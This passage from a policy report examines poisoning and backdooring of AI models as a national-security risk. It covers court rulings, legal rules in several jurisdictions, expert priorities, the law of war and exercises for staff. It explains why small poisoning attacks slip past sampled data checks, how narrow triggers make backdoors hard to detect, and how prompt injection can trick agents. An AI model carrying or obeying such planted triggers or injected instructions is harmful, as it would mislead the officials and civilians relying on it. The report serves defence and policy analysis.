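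On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force and lets the department order contractors to remove Claude from work they do for it.

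The rulings concern the government's legal powers. They aren't evidence that anyone has corrupted Claude, and neither case depended on interference by a foreign state. If the appeals court's interpretation stands, the Pentagon will find it easier to exclude a supplier whose model it considers unreliable, without proving sabotage. That could help in a real attack, when proof may take years. It could also make a designation less informative, since it might mean that a spy has planted a backdoor or that a company has refused a contract clause.

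Excluding developers also makes it harder to check a model for corruption. One of the better checks is to compare it with a model from a different developer, and each exclusion leaves the department with fewer models to compare.

### Rules in Europe, NATO and China

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the few legal duties that name data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on the ready-made models that developers build on. High-risk uses include law enforcement and safety components in electricity and water networks. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

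The act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It will therefore require a developer that sells safety software for a power grid to consider poisoned data, but won't place that duty on one that builds a targeting tool solely for an army. The army might still benefit from the act if it buys a civilian product that the developer has had to secure, or one of the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have separate security duties.

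Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, says developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore tells them to document where the data came from and how they used it, so that they can trace the affected models later.

NATO's principles for responsible AI, which its members adopted in 2021, are broad enough to cover all three aims. Under them, members should test the security and robustness of their AI throughout its life, watch for unintended behaviour, and be able to switch a system off. Under NATO's strategy from the same year, members should also protect their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. The principles leave each country to choose its methods and decide what to fall back on after a system has been switched off.

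China gives its officials much more direct access to AI systems. According to Remler, its rules for generative AI let the authorities see training data and model parameters, and require developers of public services to pass a security assessment before release. He considers the rules an instrument of political control, and the requirement that AI "reflect socialist core values" supports this view. The same access could help officials look for foreign poisoning, but it also lets them demand changes of their own.

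Chinese inspectors would find it hard to catch a small attack by reading samples. A technical standard from 2024 tells developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and to make sure that at least 96% are acceptable. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had the equivalent of about 155 million documents in its training data. The chance that a sample of 4,000 would include even one of the poisoned ones is:

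1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 155,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Even if a checker did find one, the dataset could still pass, since the standard mainly covers illegal and politically harmful content. It works better for that purpose because a source full of banned material will show up in a modest sample.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI data security, 2025 | Nobody; it is advice | Keeping corruption out |
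| Joint guidance on industrial control systems, 2025 | Nobody; it is advice | Keeping corruption out and working through failures |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon and, through it, contractors | Keeping corruption out and detecting it |
| Section 3252 | The Pentagon | Excluding suppliers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk civilian systems, from December 2027 | Keeping corruption out and detecting it |
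| British code of practice, 2025 | Nobody; it is advice | Keeping corruption out and tracing it afterwards |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Member governments, as a political commitment | All three aims, in general terms |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Providers of public services | Keeping out banned content |

### How specialists rank the problem

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society. The team held structured interviews, refined the results at a workshop, and ranked areas of work separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness.

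A national strategy to deter states from the "theft or sabotage" of critical AI assets ranked first for importance. It is the only one of the ten most important areas whose description mentions sabotage, and none of the ten is specifically about poisoned data. The list also includes a hardware module to protect weights from theft or misuse, and formal verification of security properties, such as whether a model can be copied out of the system without authorisation.

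Some of the other areas would help against corruption even though they don't mention it. Sharing incident reports, which ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, could reveal that several developers had found the same planted text. Detailed permissions for AI agents ranked third for importance. They would limit the damage from a prompt injection, since an agent that can't delete email can't be tricked into deleting it.

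Deterrence isn't among the six most cost-effective areas, perhaps because it would be so hard to achieve. A government has to know whom to punish, and it may never identify an attacker who quietly degrades a model. A public threat of punishment would do more to deter break-ins at a developer than the posting of false pages, which anyone could have written.

A group this small can't represent the whole field, and an area could rank a few places higher because of who attended the workshop. Three of the authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and standards for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the companies involved. The conflict is a smaller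 concern for deterrence, which came first, because that result has no obvious benefit for Irregular.

The ranking fits a wider pattern in which theft gets more attention than degradation. The American advisory of September 2026, for example, is about copying. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives will correct the imbalance. They propose voluntary frameworks from NIST and new research programmes on detecting corrupted models.

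Governments are partly justified in focusing more on theft of AI models than on sabotage. Developers report copying on a large scale, while nobody has publicly confirmed that a state degraded another government's AI. Many protections also work against both. For example, limiting who can open a weights file and logging every access makes both theft and sabotage harder. Attacks through public training data or retrieved documents are neglected. They need no break-in, and securing the weights doesn't stop them, so a government with a little more money for AI security would probably get more from spending it on defenses against these attacks.

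### Is corrupting data an attack under the law of war?

The law of armed conflict strictly limits attacks. A force may not attack civilians or civilian objects, must avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Putting a false number in a database doesn't look violent, so lawyers disagree about when these limits apply.

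The narrowest of the main positions defines a cyber attack by physical harm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would also count a loss of function that requires someone to replace physical parts. Most didn't regard data as an object, so merely altering data wouldn't count. Roy Schöndorf, a senior Israeli government lawyer, took a similar view in 2020.

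France uses a broader test. Its defence ministry said in a 2019 paper that an operation is an attack if it stops the targeted system, even temporarily, from providing the service it was set up to provide. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise counts operations designed to disable a computer as attacks, and argues that essential civilian data, such as medical records, should have the same protection as paper files.

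Quiet degradation is harder to classify than an outage, even under the broader tests. A summarising tool that miscounts one class of submarine still provides its service on every other subject, and its users think it is working. A lawyer could argue either that it no longer provides a reliable service or that it was never disabled.

These positions differ less when an operation is likely to kill people. If a state corrupted a hospital's dosing software, or made an enemy's targeting tool mistake buses for missile launchers, the operation should count as an attack under any of these views because of the expected deaths. The law would then forbid the operation if it was aimed at civilians, however small the change to the data.

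The classification matters less if the target is an enemy's military intelligence tool, because a force may lawfully attack such a target anyway. The law has also long allowed ruses of war, including decoys and misinformation. Planting a false report for an enemy's AI to read is probably a ruse, just as it would be if the reader were an enemy officer. However, it is unlawful to kill or capture enemies by faking a protected status, so a force that disguised its tanks as ambulances to fool image-recognition software before an ambush would be in serious legal trouble.

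Poisoning public data is harder to justify as an attack on a military target because the attacker can't choose who trains on it. The same false page could end up in the training data of both an army and a hospital. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would be less dangerous to civilians, much as Fast16's conditions kept it from affecting car-crash simulations. A narrow trigger can therefore make a backdoor both harder to detect and easier to defend legally.

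Another gap is that these rules apply during an armed conflict, but a state would often plant its backdoor years earlier. In peacetime, the questions are whether the operation violated another state's sovereignty or unlawfully intervened in its affairs, and governments disagree about those too. Britain, for example, has said there is no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations, while France says there is.

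### Planning to work with unreliable AI

The clearest advice on how to keep operating when AI may be corrupted comes from Israel, where Hershkovitz tells the officials responsible for a mission to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. He wants an agency to know where its data came from, how it got into the system and how much confidence it deserves, and to decide in advance what staff will do when they can no longer trust it. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project behind his study, but the advice is a researcher's and not government policy.

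An agency can take the obvious step of switching off the tool only if it has enough staff to do the work by hand. Suppose 300 reports arrive each night and each takes a person ten minutes to read. That is 50 hours of reading, which six analysts could almost finish in an eight-hour shift. If the agency had cut the team to three since buying the tool, they would get through 144 reports, just under half. Losing staff therefore poses a similar risk to the loss of manual skills that the industrial guidance warns about. The agency would need to decide in advance which reports people read first and who it could call in to help.

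Armed forces already prepare for other technology to be unreliable. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. A navigator can check a satellite position against the stars or a coastline, but someone who doubts an AI summary has to read the original reports, which takes much longer and doesn't help if the reports are false.

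There is little public evidence that staff practise with corrupted AI, and Hershkovitz listed the wargames he recommends among the gaps in research. ExecutiveGov advertises a panel for February 2027 on how commanders can trust insights from commercial and open-source data, but this shows only interest in the problem, not that staff are practising for it. Intelligence agencies may have held exercises in secret.

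Banerjee and Aarne propose a different kind of exercise, in which the government organises attacks on AI developers. Intelligence agency teams would test the developers' networks, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. This could answer one of the largest open questions about poisoning, whether methods that work on small models also work on the biggest commercial ones, but it wouldn't show what analysts do with the results.

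To find that out, an exercise would need to give some teams an uncorrupted tool and others a corrupted one. It could also warn half the teams in each group that an enemy may have tampered with the system.

| | Healthy tool | Corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | How well staff normally work | Whether staff notice the errors unprompted |
| Warning | What needless suspicion costs | Whether a warning helps staff find the errors |

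The teams with an uncorrupted tool and a warning would be like a government facing Delaney's bluff, in which a rival falsely claims to have corrupted the government's models. If these teams rejected many correct reports or took twice as long to decide, the claim alone would have caused some of the harm of a real attack. Commanders could then compare that harm with the errors that unwarned teams missed, and decide how much evidence they would need before telling staff to distrust a tool.
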